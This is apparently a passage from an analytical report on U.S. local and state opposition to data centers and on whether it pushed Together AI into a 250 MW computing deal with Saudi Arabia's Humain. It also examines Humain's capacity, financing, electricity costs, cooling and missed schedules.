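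Most of these places are small, and some of the measures were only advisory. The elections for governor matter more, since a governor can withhold state permits for every site at once. Thomas counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned data centers, or 41% of the country's planned capacity.

More than half of that is in Texas. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of grid connections in August and froze some state environmental permits in September. He then lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who wants to stop all approvals until the legislature passes new rules. The grid operator's audit report is due on 10 December, and Abbott could still reopen permitting before he leaves office in January. If he doesn't, the freeze could last about eight months, until the legislature finishes its session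 at the end of May. Barkin and colleagues estimate it could last nearly a year if developers have to wait for new laws to take effect.

The 41% is not a forecast of lost capacity. Thomas points out that the winners promised pauses and new rules, not bans, and that projects under construction are less exposed. Many planned projects will also never be built, whoever is governor. By April, developers and other large users had asked the Texas grid operator to connect more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of that to be phantom demand from data centers.

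The capacity likely to open soon is a better measure of the risk. Barkin and colleagues expected the United States to add 62.2 GW in 2028, most of it not yet under construction, and Texas accounts for close to 30% of that, or about 18 GW. An eight-month freeze could delay a good part of the Texas capacity until 2029 but would not cancel it all. Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026) is gloomier, estimating that 46 to 70 GW in seven states could be delayed beyond 2030 or canceled. It deserves little weight because it does not explain how it reached that range.

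The election of these governors is also weaker evidence about public opinion than the local measures, which were only about data centers. Democrats won across the country on the same day, and voters had many reasons to choose them. In September, Data Center Watch had found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

### Lost, delayed or moved

When a project is blocked, the town loses the tax revenue it would have brought, but the country doesn't necessarily lose computing capacity, because the developer may build the same thing somewhere else. There is no public count of where blocked projects go, but indirect evidence suggests that some move to other sites in the United States.

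Most local bans are in metropolitan areas, while about two-thirds of new facilities are going to rural areas (Tilton, 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*). Bans may be pushing developers out of the cities, but rural land is also cheaper and easier to assemble, so they might have gone there anyway. CBRE found that Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia, the oldest big market, in capacity under construction. Northern Virginia has both strong opposition and an overloaded grid, and the figures don't separate their effects.

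Relocating projects is getting harder, though. By August, most states had at least one city or county that had taken steps to pause data center construction, as Aton reported in *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Superior's moratorium shows how one proposal can lead the next town to pause construction before a developer arrives. Statewide pauses are a bigger obstacle, since a developer that cannot build anywhere in Texas or New York has to start again in another state, with a new utility and a new place in the queue for power.

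The evidence so far suggests that opposition has mainly delayed projects. The projects it has most clearly stopped were early plans for which nobody had ordered equipment. Opponents have rarely stopped a well-funded project, but they have added months to permits and hearings. A developer that promised a customer a delivery date can lose the contract over a delay of a few months. For a company like Together AI, which wants chips in 2027, a year's delay could be as bad as a cancellation.

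### The complaints, and what research says about bills

Gallup asked opponents in April to explain their views in their own words. Half mentioned the resources data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise from cooling equipment and generators. About a fifth were concerned about traffic, land and the quality of local life, and a similar share gave economic reasons such as higher utility bills.

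Complaints about water are mostly local. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, estimated that American data centers directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023. That is a tiny share of national water use, but one large site with evaporative cooling can strain a small town's supply.

People on both sides bring up jobs. Among Americans who would welcome a data center, 55% told Gallup it would create jobs. Building a large campus can employ thousands of people for a few years, but a finished data center often needs only one or two hundred workers. Secrecy has also made residents distrustful. Developers have asked local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents sometimes learned which company was behind a project only after their council had discussed it for months.

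The complaint about electricity bills is the easiest to test. A resident quoted by Fortune said the cost of new infrastructure goes to "the consumers of the utility" and not to the developer. This can happen, depending on whether the grid has spare capacity.

Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on plants and power lines and sells a billion kilowatt-hours. Leaving out fuel, customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then raises sales by a fifth. If the existing plants and lines can handle it, the utility spreads the same costs over more electricity and the price falls to 8.3 cents. If the utility has to spend another $40 million a year on new equipment, the price rises to 11.7 cents, unless the data center pays the difference.

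Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, compared electricity prices across the states and found in 2025 that growing demand had tended to lower average prices through 2024. Most of the price increases had other causes, including the cost of replacing old lines and poles, repairs after storms and wildfires, and natural gas prices. The researchers found no sign that data centers had driven up bills across the country, but they used state averages, so customers of a particular utility could still have paid more because of a data center.

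Later evidence from PJM, the largest American grid operator, points the other way. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio, and in Washington, D.C. It holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and utilities pass the cost on to their customers. The price for the year starting in June 2025 was about nine times the previous year's. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that auction's $14.7 billion cost to data centers, including some that were in the demand forecast but not yet built. Over three auctions, the monitor attributed $23.1 billion to data centers.

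The complaint was mostly wrong about national prices up to 2024, but it has been right for PJM's customers since mid-2025. Those customers include Ohioans, who voted on more data center measures in November than residents of any other state. The PJM finding doesn't directly apply to Texas or Georgia, where utilities buy power under different rules.

### What companies and the president have offered

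Technology companies have responded mainly by offering to pay. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to cover the full cost of the power its data centers use, so that they would not raise residents' bills. In March, Amazon, Google, Meta and other companies signed a voluntary pledge at the White House to pay for the new power plants and grid upgrades they need. Regulators still have to turn such promises into electricity rates. Amazon and Google have also begun to drop their nondisclosure agreements, according to Barkin and colleagues, who expect most developers to accept conditions like these because they raise the price of a project without stopping it.

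President Trump has tried both threats and incentives. On 31 August, the day Together AI announced its Saudi deal, he wrote that communities that turn data centers away risk becoming "backwards and poor". A month later he told reporters that people living near data centers could receive a dividend. He repeated the idea in a 21 October post, saying that unpopular projects had become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck". Stanciuc notes that Trump gave no amount and did not say who would set the payments or whether companies would have to make them.

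Paying each household might win over people who mainly fear higher bills, but it would not address the noise or water use, which many opponents care more about. In Gallup's March survey, 73% of Americans who worried about the cost and supply of energy opposed a local data center, compared with 65% of those who did not. The gap was much larger for worry about the environment, at 78% compared with 52%.

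## Did the opposition cause the Saudi deal?

American opposition to data centers was probably one reason for the Saudi deal, but not the main one. Together AI was discussing data centers in Saudi Arabia by October 2025, before American communities adopted most of their bans, and Saudi Aramco's venture fund had owned shares in the company since 2023. Together AI also needed more chips than it could afford to buy, and Humain was willing to pay for them.

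### What Prakash told reporters

The best evidence that opposition mattered is Prakash's remark to The New York Times that cancellations and moratoriums were making American capacity "even more constrained". He presumably knows why his company signed, and a shortage at home is a good reason to look abroad. Business Report and Techstrong IT also link the deal to the opposition, but both seem to rely on the same interview, so they add no independent support.

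Prakash was describing the American market, though, not how Together AI chose its site. In the passages other outlets quoted, he did not name an American project that the company had lost. The word "even" also implies that capacity was already short for other reasons.

He expects more computing capacity to be built abroad than in the United States in 2027, according to Sacra, whose wording leaves unclear whether he meant Together AI's own capacity or the whole industry's. For Together AI, that follows almost automatically from the Humain deal, which would add about twice the company's current capacity. It would be a much bolder forecast for the whole industry, since SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to open in the United States that year.

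Prakash discussed the company's growth in at least two earlier interviews. In October 2025, he named power as the most notable constraint and described progress on sites in Maryland and Memphis, with more to follow, according to a summary by theCUBE. In July 2026, he said that serving AI models had "become a compute-bound business", according to SiliconANGLE's *Together AI positions open-weight AI models as the enterprise moat* (2026). Neither summary mentions local opposition. Both condense longer videos, so he may have mentioned it, but it was evidently not his main theme.

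### The talks and the Saudi money

In October 2025 The Information reported that Together AI had discussed working on data centers in Saudi Arabia, citing two people involved in the discussions and a third who knew about them. *AI startup Together mulls working on data centers in Saudi Arabia* (Gad, 2025) named Humain as the partner on 15 October. It was not clear at that point whether Together AI would own any of the buildings or chips.

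Saudi investors had been backing Together AI for much longer. Together AI's *Our $102.5M Series A* (2023) lists Prosperity7 among the investors in a round that closed that November. Reuters' *Together AI notches $3.3 billion valuation after General Catalyst-led fundraising* identifies Prosperity7 as the venture capital fund of Aramco Ventures. Prosperity7 co-led the $305 million round in February 2025. By March 2026, Together AI was in talks to raise another $1 billion, according to a report that Stanciuc cites, and in July it raised $800 million in a round led by Aramco Ventures.

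The table sets these dates beside the growth of American opposition.

| Date | Together AI | Opposition in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Aramco's fund invests for the first time | Few local bans |
| February 2025 | Aramco's fund co-leads a $305M round | Opponents have blocked or delayed about $64B of projects by March |
| June 2025 | Plan for nearly 100,000 chips in Europe | Few local bans |
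| October 2025 | Press reports Saudi talks | A Virginia judge has voided a large rezoning in August |
| March 2026 | Talks on a new funding round | At least 75 projects blocked or delayed in three months |
| July 2026 | Aramco Ventures leads an $800M round | New York pauses large data centers |
| August 2026 | Humain deal announced | More than 300 bans and moratoriums adopted since 2023 |

The surge of bans in 2026 cannot have started talks that were under way in 2025, but it could have helped to close them. Opposition grew quickly in the ten months between the first press report and the announcement. By January, Fortune (2026) was describing once-sleepy town meetings filled with angry residents. This might have led a company considering a small Saudi site to choose a big one.

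Opposition could also have played some part in the talks from the beginning, since developers were losing projects to it well before October 2025. But it was a much smaller problem then. If Together AI was already worried about it, Prakash could have said so when an interviewer asked him that month about the limits on growth.

### Aramco on both sides

Aramco is a shareholder in both companies. Nexithon Technologies puts Aramco's stake in Humain at 49%. No stronger source confirms that figure, but it is consistent with the Public Investment Fund holding a majority.

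Aramco's stake in Together AI is much smaller. The investors in the July round together paid $800 million for just under 10% of the company, which was valued at $8.3 billion. Even with its earlier investments, Aramco probably owns no more than 10 to 15%. If the 49% figure is right, then for every $100 of profit that the contract assigns to Humain instead of Together AI, Aramco gains $49 and loses perhaps $10 to $15. It therefore had a good reason to send Together AI to Humain, regardless of US opposition to data centers.

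Aramco's fund, Prosperity7, said publicly that it wanted more than shares in Together AI. Abhishek Shukla, a managing director at the fund, said in July that it would work with the company "not just on this round but on scaling compute and capacity globally", according to Verdict. The companies announced the Humain deal two months later.

Humain had its own reasons to want the deal. According to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026), the company was looking for outside investors as the Saudi government cut spending, and it could have difficulty finding customers for its data centers. An American company with a million developers on its platform would help with both problems.

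None of this proves that Aramco made the deal a condition of its investment. A shareholder with 10 or 15% can't force a company to sign a contract, and the other investors would have objected to a bad one, though Nvidia, which has invested in Together AI since 2023, might have been easy to persuade because it sells chips to Humain. But the relationship explains why Together AI was talking to Humain. American opposition doesn't explain that, because a company that only wanted to avoid hostile neighbors could have gone to many other countries.

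### Who pays for the chips

Together AI could not have bought 120,000 chips on its own. Humain's November loan for chips, at up to $11.7 million per megawatt, gives a rough idea of the cost. At that rate, chips for 250 MW would cost $2.9 billion, and probably much more, because a loan usually covers only part of the price. Together AI has raised about $1.33 billion in total, by Sacra's count.

The arrangement also goes against the company's aim a year earlier. In October 2025, according to Gad, it was starting to buy its own Nvidia chips instead of leasing them, to keep more of each sale. Together AI seems to have decided that getting a lot of capacity quickly was worth giving Humain a share of the revenue.

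Humain's money doesn't fully explain why Together AI chose Saudi Arabia, because other investors were also prepared to pay for chips. In Together AI's *Announcing our $800M Series C to accelerate the shift to open-source AI* (2026), Prakash wrote that the company had commitments for over 500 MW of computing capacity, which its new investors would pay for separately. He did not give locations.

The 500 MW may include Humain's 250 MW, since Aramco led the funding round and Shukla was already talking about adding capacity around the world. But Prakash attributed the commitments to "new investors", an odd description of Aramco, and his list of investors did not include Humain.

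Knowing whether the 500 MW includes the Saudi project would help to date the decision. If it does, Together AI had a commitment from Humain by 1 July, two weeks before New York's governor ordered the first statewide moratorium. If it does not, the company had 750 MW coming from two sets of partners, and some of the 500 MW could be in the United States.

### A shortage with several causes

Together AI would have needed much more capacity even without US opposition to data centers. Sacra estimates that its annualized revenue grew more than 60%, from about $618 million at the end of 2025 to $1 billion in February.

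Prakash's own figures show even faster growth, but one of them is probably wrong. He told SiliconANGLE that the company had gone from 30 billion tokens a month to over 400 trillion in nine months. Sacra's estimates imply that Together AI was earning at least $15 million a month from tokens at the end of 2025. If it sold only 30 billion tokens a month, it would have had to charge at least $500 per million, when most open-weight models cost a few dollars at most. He may have meant 30 trillion, which would still make the increase about 13-fold.

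Together AI would probably be looking for sites on several continents even without the US opposition, because it plans to grow so much. In July, the company planned to expand its infrastructure about 50-fold over five years, according to Verdict. This is probably the source of Middle East AI News's claim that the Saudi deal alone would allow 50-fold growth. Measured in electricity, 50 times the current capacity of about 125 MW would be more than 6 GW, and the Saudi project would supply about 4% of that. The company may instead be counting computing power, in which case newer chips would provide part of the increase.

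In their press release, Together AI and Humain cited power as a main reason for choosing Saudi Arabia. The chief executive of Siemens Energy has also said that the kingdom can supply data centers with electricity faster than the United States can (Arab News, *Saudi Arabia can power AI data centers at faster pace than US*, 2026). His company sells power equipment, so he is well informed but not neutral.

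Opposition adds to the American shortage of data center space, but it could have had only a limited effect on this deal. Together AI wants most of its Saudi chips in 2027, and local moratoriums had held up only about 6% of the American capacity due that year. A bigger problem for Together AI was probably that larger companies had already reserved most of the space.

When almost no data center space is vacant, even a small reduction in supply can raise prices a lot. Landlords who expect fewer competitors in 2028 can also ask for higher rents and longer contracts now. Together AI might have noticed this before opponents had stopped any building it wanted to use. This is probably the most plausible way opposition could have affected the deal.

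### Customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa

The other reason Together AI and Humain gave in the release was fast connections to customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. This is a good argument for customers in the Gulf but a weak one for much of Europe. London is about 4,900 km from Riyadh and about 5,900 km from the data centers of Northern Virginia. Light in a fiber-optic cable travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so the shorter distance saves around 10 milliseconds on a round trip. A less direct cable route could easily cancel out that saving.

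Together AI already has a better site than Saudi Arabia for serving Europe. Its data center in Sweden, which opened in September 2025 according to Sacra, is closer to users in northern and central Europe. Unlike a Saudi data center, it can also serve businesses that have to keep their data inside the European Union.

The company's best-known customers, including Cursor, Cognition and Decagon, are American. Their users are all over the world, and Prakash said in SiliconANGLE's *Inside the rise of AI-native computing* (2025) that fast-growing customers were distributing their products internationally. Some of their work, such as training or processing large batches of documents, can run anywhere. So American customers could use the Saudi chips too, but being close to Europe matters little for that kind of work.

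### Sites in the United States and Europe

No American community is known to have blocked a Together AI project. In Memphis, the best-known fight is over SpaceXAI. The New Region's *Memphis AI data center fuels pollution fight in Black neighborhood* (2026) describes the smell of rotten eggs in Boxtown, a few miles from a power plant that supplies one of SpaceXAI's data centers. Together AI has not said that the city's temporary pause affects its site, which was already in progress in October 2025.

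Opponents could have stopped a smaller project without much publicity. Together AI also tends to move into buildings that other companies have developed. Its job advertisement for a *Director, Data Center Operations* describes the work as "taking pre-built environments" and installing power, cooling and computers in them. The developer usually applies for rezoning and faces the residents. If a town turns the developer down, the public may never learn that Together AI was going to be a tenant.

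The lack of a blocked project is therefore only weak evidence that opposition had no effect. It counts more against Gizmodo's word "fleeing", because the word implies that something drove Together AI out of a place, and nobody has identified a place it had to leave.

Together AI was also still expanding in the United States after the Saudi talks became public. In November 2025, its partners were running liquid-cooled Nvidia systems in Maryland and manufacturing more of its servers in Texas, according to StorageNewsletter (2025). The IBM deal of August 2026 added another American supplier.

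The American expansion seems to have gone more slowly than planned. In November 2024, Together AI and the Canadian hardware company Hypertec said they had secured space in North America and Europe and could install more than 100,000 chips during 2025 (AIwire, 2024). Three months later, Together AI (2025) announced that it had secured 200 MW of power and was installing chips at several North American data centers. But in August 2026 it apparently had only about 125 MW, enough for around 60,000 chips at the Saudi project's ratio of chips to power.

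The company hasn't explained the gap. Late chips, unfinished buildings, a lack of money or problems with local permits could all be responsible. But Together AI was already behind on its plans for 2025, when there were far fewer bans.

Together AI's plans abroad also predate the backlash of 2026. It was using data centers in the European Union by 2023. In June 2025 it announced a plan with Hypertec and the developer 5C for nearly 100,000 chips in Europe, starting with France, Britain, Italy and Portugal. Hypertec (2025) described the plan as the partners' first joint project outside North America and put its capacity at up to 2 GW. At the Saudi project's ratio of power to chips, 100,000 chips would need only about 210 MW, so the 2 GW must be a long-term maximum.

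The European plan includes almost as many chips as the Saudi one, and Together AI announced it more than a year earlier. But it runs through 2028, and the partners were still evaluating the first sites, according to Sacra. Humain promised its chips sooner and was paying for them, which may be why the Saudi project moved ahead.

### Sole cause, one pressure or a convenient explanation

The opposition was almost certainly not the sole cause of the deal. Together AI had at least three other good reasons to sign: it was short of capacity, it could not afford the chips, and one of its main investors owned part of Humain.

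Opposition was much more likely one of several pressures than the sole cause. Prakash said roughly this, and it fits a market where power, equipment and local permission were all hard to get. The deal would probably have happened without the moratoriums, perhaps later or on a smaller scale.

Together AI may also have wanted the deal anyway and cited opposition as a convenient explanation. An American company that takes Saudi state money and runs advanced chips in the Gulf can expect awkward questions, and a lack of room at home is a good answer to them. But the explanation would be convenient even if it were true, so its convenience is only weak evidence against it. The stronger reason for doubt is that Prakash does not appear to have emphasized opposition before the deal was public.

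The most useful evidence would be a list of the American sites that Together AI considered in 2025 and 2026, with the reason it rejected each one. If most of them fell through because of moratoriums or failed rezonings, opposition was a serious cause. If the company had offers of American space for 2027 and turned them down because Humain was cheaper, opposition was mostly an explanation it gave the press. Higher rents would be harder to interpret, because they reflect every cause of the shortage.

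Drafts of the Humain agreement would also help. If the two companies had settled on 250 MW by the end of 2025, the bans of 2026 can't have determined the project's size. If they were discussing 50 MW then and raised it the following summer, opposition is a more likely cause, although growth in demand over the same months would explain the increase just as well.

If Together AI sells shares to the public in the United States, it will have to disclose large transactions in which a shareholder who owns more than 5% of the company has a significant interest. Aramco probably owns more than that, so the filing could show whether Aramco's July investment and the Humain contract were negotiated together.

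## What does Saudi Arabia offer, and can Humain deliver it?

Saudi Arabia offers land, electricity and state money on a scale that few American counties could match, and its residents have little power to stop a project. But as of late 2026, Humain had very little computing capacity known to be running and had missed most of its earlier target dates. Humain will probably deliver part of Together AI's 250 MW in 2027 and the rest in 2028.

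### The price of electricity

Rajit Nanda, chief executive of the developer DataVolt, expects Saudi Arabia's energy, connectivity and geography to make it one of the world's largest exporters of computing power within eight to ten years, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia bets on exporting computing, AI to the world* (2026). Tareq Amin, Humain's chief executive, makes much the same case in an interview with Martin (2026), *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, citing "predictable energy tariff rates" and low-cost energy but giving no price.

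The standard Saudi industrial tariff has long been 18 halalas per kilowatt-hour, or about 4.8 US cents. American industrial customers pay about 8.5 cents on average. Humain may have negotiated a different rate, so this comparison is rough.

Suppose Together AI's computers draw 250 MW and cooling and other overhead add 40% in the Saudi heat. The site would use about 3.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, at a cost of $147 million. An efficient American site with 20% overhead would use 2.6 billion, at a cost of about $223 million. Electricity would therefore cost about $76 million a year less in Saudi Arabia, even with the extra cooling.

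A year's savings on electricity would equal only 1.5% of the $5 billion in annual sales that the partners expect. One month of full sales would be worth more than five years of those savings. Getting power a few months earlier is therefore worth far more to Together AI than getting it cheaply, so the value of the Saudi offer depends mainly on speed.

Saudi Arabia should easily be able to power one site. Its electricity demand peaks at more than 70 GW on summer afternoons, mostly because of air conditioning, and falls far below that in winter. Together AI's site would add about 0.5% to the peak. But Humain's long-term plan for 6 GW of computers could add 12%, including cooling, and the kingdom would have to build power plants for it because data centers can't shut down during the summer peak.

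Gas has supplied roughly two-thirds of Saudi electricity in recent years, and oil most of the rest. The government wants half to come from renewable sources by 2030. Solar developers there have offered some of the lowest prices in the world, below 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, but a data center also needs power at night. With the recent electricity mix, Together AI's site would cause about 2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year, roughly twice as much as the American site in the comparison.

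Amin said in late 2025 that the first stage of Humain's joint venture with AMD and Cisco would run entirely on renewable energy, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. He may have meant that Humain would buy as much solar power over a year as the site uses, in which case gas and oil plants would still supply the site after dark.

### Cooling and water in the desert

Summer afternoons in Riyadh often reach 43 to 45 °C. A data center can cool its chips using little electricity when the outside air is cooler than the water in its pipes. Otherwise it needs chillers, which work like large refrigerators and use much more. Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin systems to accept water as warm as 45 °C, so they might need chillers only on the hottest days. Older air-cooled machines would need them for much of the year.

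Cooling a data center by evaporating water saves electricity but uses up the water. American data centers that cool this way often consume about 1.8 liters for each kilowatt-hour their computers use. At that rate, 250 MW of computers would consume about 3.9 billion liters (a billion gallons) a year, about 6% of what all American data centers directly consumed in 2023.

Saudi Arabia has no permanent rivers, and its cities rely heavily on desalinated seawater. Desalinating water for this site and pumping it to Riyadh would take energy equal to only about 1% of the electricity the site uses, so a company that can pay for the power can also afford the water. The burden on the public depends on whether the kingdom builds more desalination plants or diverts water from households. Humain has not published how much water it expects to use.

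### Land, permits and the right to object

Humain has plenty of land. It holds more than 200 plots for possible data centers, according to Nexithon Technologies. The largest known site is at Al-Saad, about 130 km east of Riyadh, where Humain plans a 6 GW campus on 24 square kilometers, according to MEED Projects' *Humain*. The campus would cover nearly three times the area of the Virginia campus whose rezoning a judge voided in 2025.

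Oxagon, the industrial city on the Red Sea where Humain is building with DataVolt, offers land already zoned for industry. Projects there skip the rezoning stage, where American opponents most often win. Even so, construction began eighteen months after the original agreement, which MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) dates to February 2025. Humain moved faster in Riyadh and Dammam, where it broke ground within about three months of the company's launch.

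Saudi residents have few ways to object to a data center. The country has no elected national legislature, and the authorities ban public protest. A landowner can petition officials or take a dispute to an administrative court, but residents can't force a referendum or vote out a council that approves one.

Resisting a state project can also be dangerous. In April 2020 security forces killed Abdul Rahim al-Huwaiti, who had refused to give up his home for NEOM, the development that includes Oxagon, and had posted videos about it. The authorities said he had fired first. No similar case is known over a data center, and a site deep in the desert has few neighbors. But the lack of protest is poor evidence that Saudis welcome these projects, because people who dislike them have good reason to keep quiet.

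### Distance to customers

A data center in Saudi Arabia saves little time for customers in London compared with one in the United States, but it is much closer to India and East Africa. The table gives the shortest possible round-trip time for a signal in a fiber-optic cable, assuming a straight route.

| Users in | From Riyadh | From Northern Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Mumbai | 28 ms | 129 ms |
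| Nairobi | 31 ms | 122 ms |
| Frankfurt | 43 ms | 65 ms |
| Singapore | 67 ms | 155 ms |

Actual delays are longer because cables follow coastlines and pass through several exchanges, but a voice assistant would still respond noticeably faster to users in Mumbai or Nairobi if it ran in Riyadh rather than Virginia. Amin wants the AMD and Cisco venture to serve a region of about 4.5 billion people in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Together AI's best-known customers are American, so the company would have to find many new ones to benefit much from the location.

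### What Humain has running

Humain has published the size of only one running system, its Nvidia cloud, and it is very small. *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026) reports a capacity of 1.1 MW. That is enough for roughly 480 of Nvidia's B300 chips. Together AI's first batch of 7,000 chips would need about fourteen times as much power, and the full project more than 200 times as much.

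Humain has at least two other systems besides the Nvidia cloud. Its AMD and Cisco cluster went live by the end of August 2026, but AMD did not give its size. In August 2025, Amin told Semafor that Humain and the American chip company Groq were hosting what they called the world's largest AI inference hub, with users in more than 130 countries. Either system could be much bigger than the Nvidia cloud. But Humain readily publishes large capacity figures for its plans, so it would probably have published the capacity of a running system if it were large.

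The table shows the main projects and how far each had got, as far as public reports show.

| Project | Capacity | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia cloud | 1.1 MW | Running |
| AMD and Cisco cluster | Not published | Running |
| Groq inference hub | Not published | Running in August 2025 |
| Riyadh and Dammam sites | 250 MW | Under construction, due by early 2027 |
| Oxagon, with DataVolt | 100 MW | Under construction, due in 2028 |
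| Al Moammar contract | 250 MW | 50 MW contracted first, 200 MW added in August 2026 |
| Nvidia expansion | 84 MW | 14 MW due to start in late 2026, 70 MW awaiting final agreements |
| AMD and Cisco, next phase | Up to 250 MW | Planned, first capacity in late 2027 |
| Al-Saad campus | 6 GW | Early contracts and tenders |
| Venture with center3 | 1 GW | Announced, starting with 250 MW |
| xAI data center | At least 500 MW | Framework agreement |

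The last two rows come from Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN secures $1.2 billion AI infrastructure financing*. Center3 is part of the Saudi telecom group stc, and xAI is the AI company that Elon Musk has since merged into SpaceX. Some rows probably overlap. For example, Al Moammar may be building part of the Riyadh and Dammam capacity.

Saudi Arabia as a whole has more experience than Humain. Its data center capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in early 2026, according to official figures that Hancock reports. (Techstrong IT's figure of 400 MW for the entire Middle East at the end of 2025 was therefore too low.) But the whole country took more than four years to add about 400 MW, and Humain has promised Together AI more than half that much in about sixteen months, while working on several other sites.

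### The chip suppliers

Humain has spread its orders across several American chip companies. In May 2025, Humain and AMD agreed to invest up to $10 billion in 500 MW of capacity over five years (AMD, 2025). They later brought in Cisco, which supplies networking equipment and whose sales staff help find customers. The three companies now aim for up to 1 GW by 2030. According to Fortune, Qualcomm agreed to supply its AI200 and AI250 chips for another 200 MW, starting in 2026.

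Humain's largest announced agreement is with Nvidia. In November 2025, Humain announced a three-year plan for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States. The 84 MW expansion of October 2026 covers about 27,000 chips, or 4.5% of that maximum. EconoTimes notes that Humain did not say whether these chips are part of the earlier total or additional to it.

Having several suppliers protects Humain if one runs short and gives it some bargaining power over prices. But an agreement for "up to" a number of chips doesn't oblige Humain to buy them all, or the supplier to reserve them. Humain also needs American export licenses, a finished building and the money to pay.

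### Dates that moved

Humain's record so far gives reason to doubt its schedule. In August 2025, Amin expected the Riyadh and Dammam sites to open in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW each at first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Saudi’s Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). A year later, Techstrong IT reported a target of 250 MW across both sites by early 2027, which is a quarter more capacity but a delay of about nine months.

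The AMD project was also about half a year late. AMD and Humain had promised "multi-exaflop capacity" by early 2026, but announced a running cluster only on 31 August. Humain could have met that target with a cluster of less than one megawatt, because about 200 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips can perform three exaflops (three quintillion calculations a second) in a low-precision format.

Oxagon has fallen much further behind. In February 2025, DataVolt planned a first phase of 1.5 GW there by 2028. That phase is now 360 MW, with only 100 MW due in 2028. The AMD and Cisco venture planned to start building its first 100 MW in 2026. Its first capacity is now due in the second half of 2027.

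Delays like these are common in the industry, including among American developers. The US government approved chip exports only in November 2025, which may explain some of the delays. War between the United States and Iran also disrupted the region in 2026, though Humain told Bloomberg that its timetable was still on track. Still, Humain has rarely delivered a large project on the date it first gave, so Together AI has little reason to expect its own project to be on time.

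The 6 GW target for 2034 is too distant to test yet. The MEED Projects listing recorded no physical progress at the Al-Saad campus in May 2026. In September, Humain chose a contractor for the campus's roads, utilities and other shared infrastructure. MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026) describes the arrangement as early contractor involvement, in which a builder usually helps with the design before the parties settle the full price. In October, Humain was still inviting bids for a 100 MW building on the campus, estimated to cost $1 billion, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026).

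Humain also has a nearer target, for 2030, which it seems to have raised recently. Hancock gave it as 1.9 GW in September, while Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gave it as 3 GW in November. Humain has not yet finished a project the size of Together AI's, and to reach 3 GW it would have to open about 750 MW a year from 2027 through 2030, or three such projects a year.

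### Who pays for Humain

Humain has rich owners. The Public Investment Fund manages about $900 billion, and Aramco is one of the world's most profitable companies. Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain at the start of November, leaving the fund with 51%. *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026) reproduces the joint press release confirming the size of the stake. Aramco is contributing $2.6 billion during 2026, along with computing equipment and other digital assets.

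Aramco's cash and both November loans come to about $3.3 billion, which would not cover even Together AI's project. Al Moammar's 250 MW contract is worth about $2.34 billion (El Chmouri and Sazonov, 2026, *Saudi brothers mint billion-dollar fortune from AI boom*). If Together AI's building costs the same and its chips cost at least $2.9 billion, Humain needs more than $5.2 billion. Humain also has to spread the $3.3 billion over all its projects.

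The state is becoming less willing to make up the difference. Hancock quotes an adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal as saying that the fund has told its companies to rely less on its money. Amin wants shareholders to provide 30% of Humain's financing and outside investors and lenders 70%, and told Martin he was getting close. He put the industry's usual building cost at $11 million to $12 million per megawatt. At that rate, 3 GW would cost $33 billion to $36 billion, and outsiders would have to provide about $24 billion of it.

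The American investment firm Blackstone, through its data center company AirTrunk, agreed with Humain on an initial investment of about $3 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025). Humain is also trying to raise a $2.5 billion fund for more data centers. It invested $3 billion in xAI before xAI merged with SpaceX, and it could sell its resulting SpaceX shares or borrow against them.

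Borrowing the rest in Saudi Arabia would be hard. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that the kingdom's data centers and cloud services will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion of debt, even if developers complete only about half of what they have announced. That is more than Saudi banks can supply, according to *AI's real bottleneck is no longer chips. It's capital and consent* (Stan, 2026). Foreign lenders could fill the gap, but they will want signed customers first.

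Amin hopes to list Humain's shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Arab News reported in September that the company had not set a firm timetable or size for the offering. A listing would bring in permanent capital and require Humain to publish audited accounts, but it would come too late to pay for chips in 2027.

### What the November loans pay for

The chip loan that Humain signed with the state lender Infra on 8 November covers about 25 MW. Another loan provides up to $373 million for substations, power lines and connections that could eventually serve 1 GW of computers. Together, the two loans are worth up to $667 million.

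Humain's loans cover 1 GW of grid connections but only 25 MW of chips. It makes sense to pay for the connections first because they take longer to build than chips take to arrive. They also cost far less. The grid loan comes to only $0.37 million per megawatt, compared with about $11.7 million for the chip loan, so spending the grid money on chips instead would have bought enough for only 32 MW more.

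Nexithon Technologies interprets the grid loan as a sign that Saudi Arabia is short of timely power connections. Amin told Martin in September that he was "not worried about grid capacity". Both can be right, since a country can have enough power plants but lack the substations to deliver power to a new campus. But a substation that Humain began financing in November 2026 may not be ready in 2027. If transformers take as long to arrive in Saudi Arabia as Introl estimates for the United States, one ordered with this loan would arrive in mid-2029. Humain could avoid that wait if it ordered transformers earlier or if Together AI's site already has a connection.

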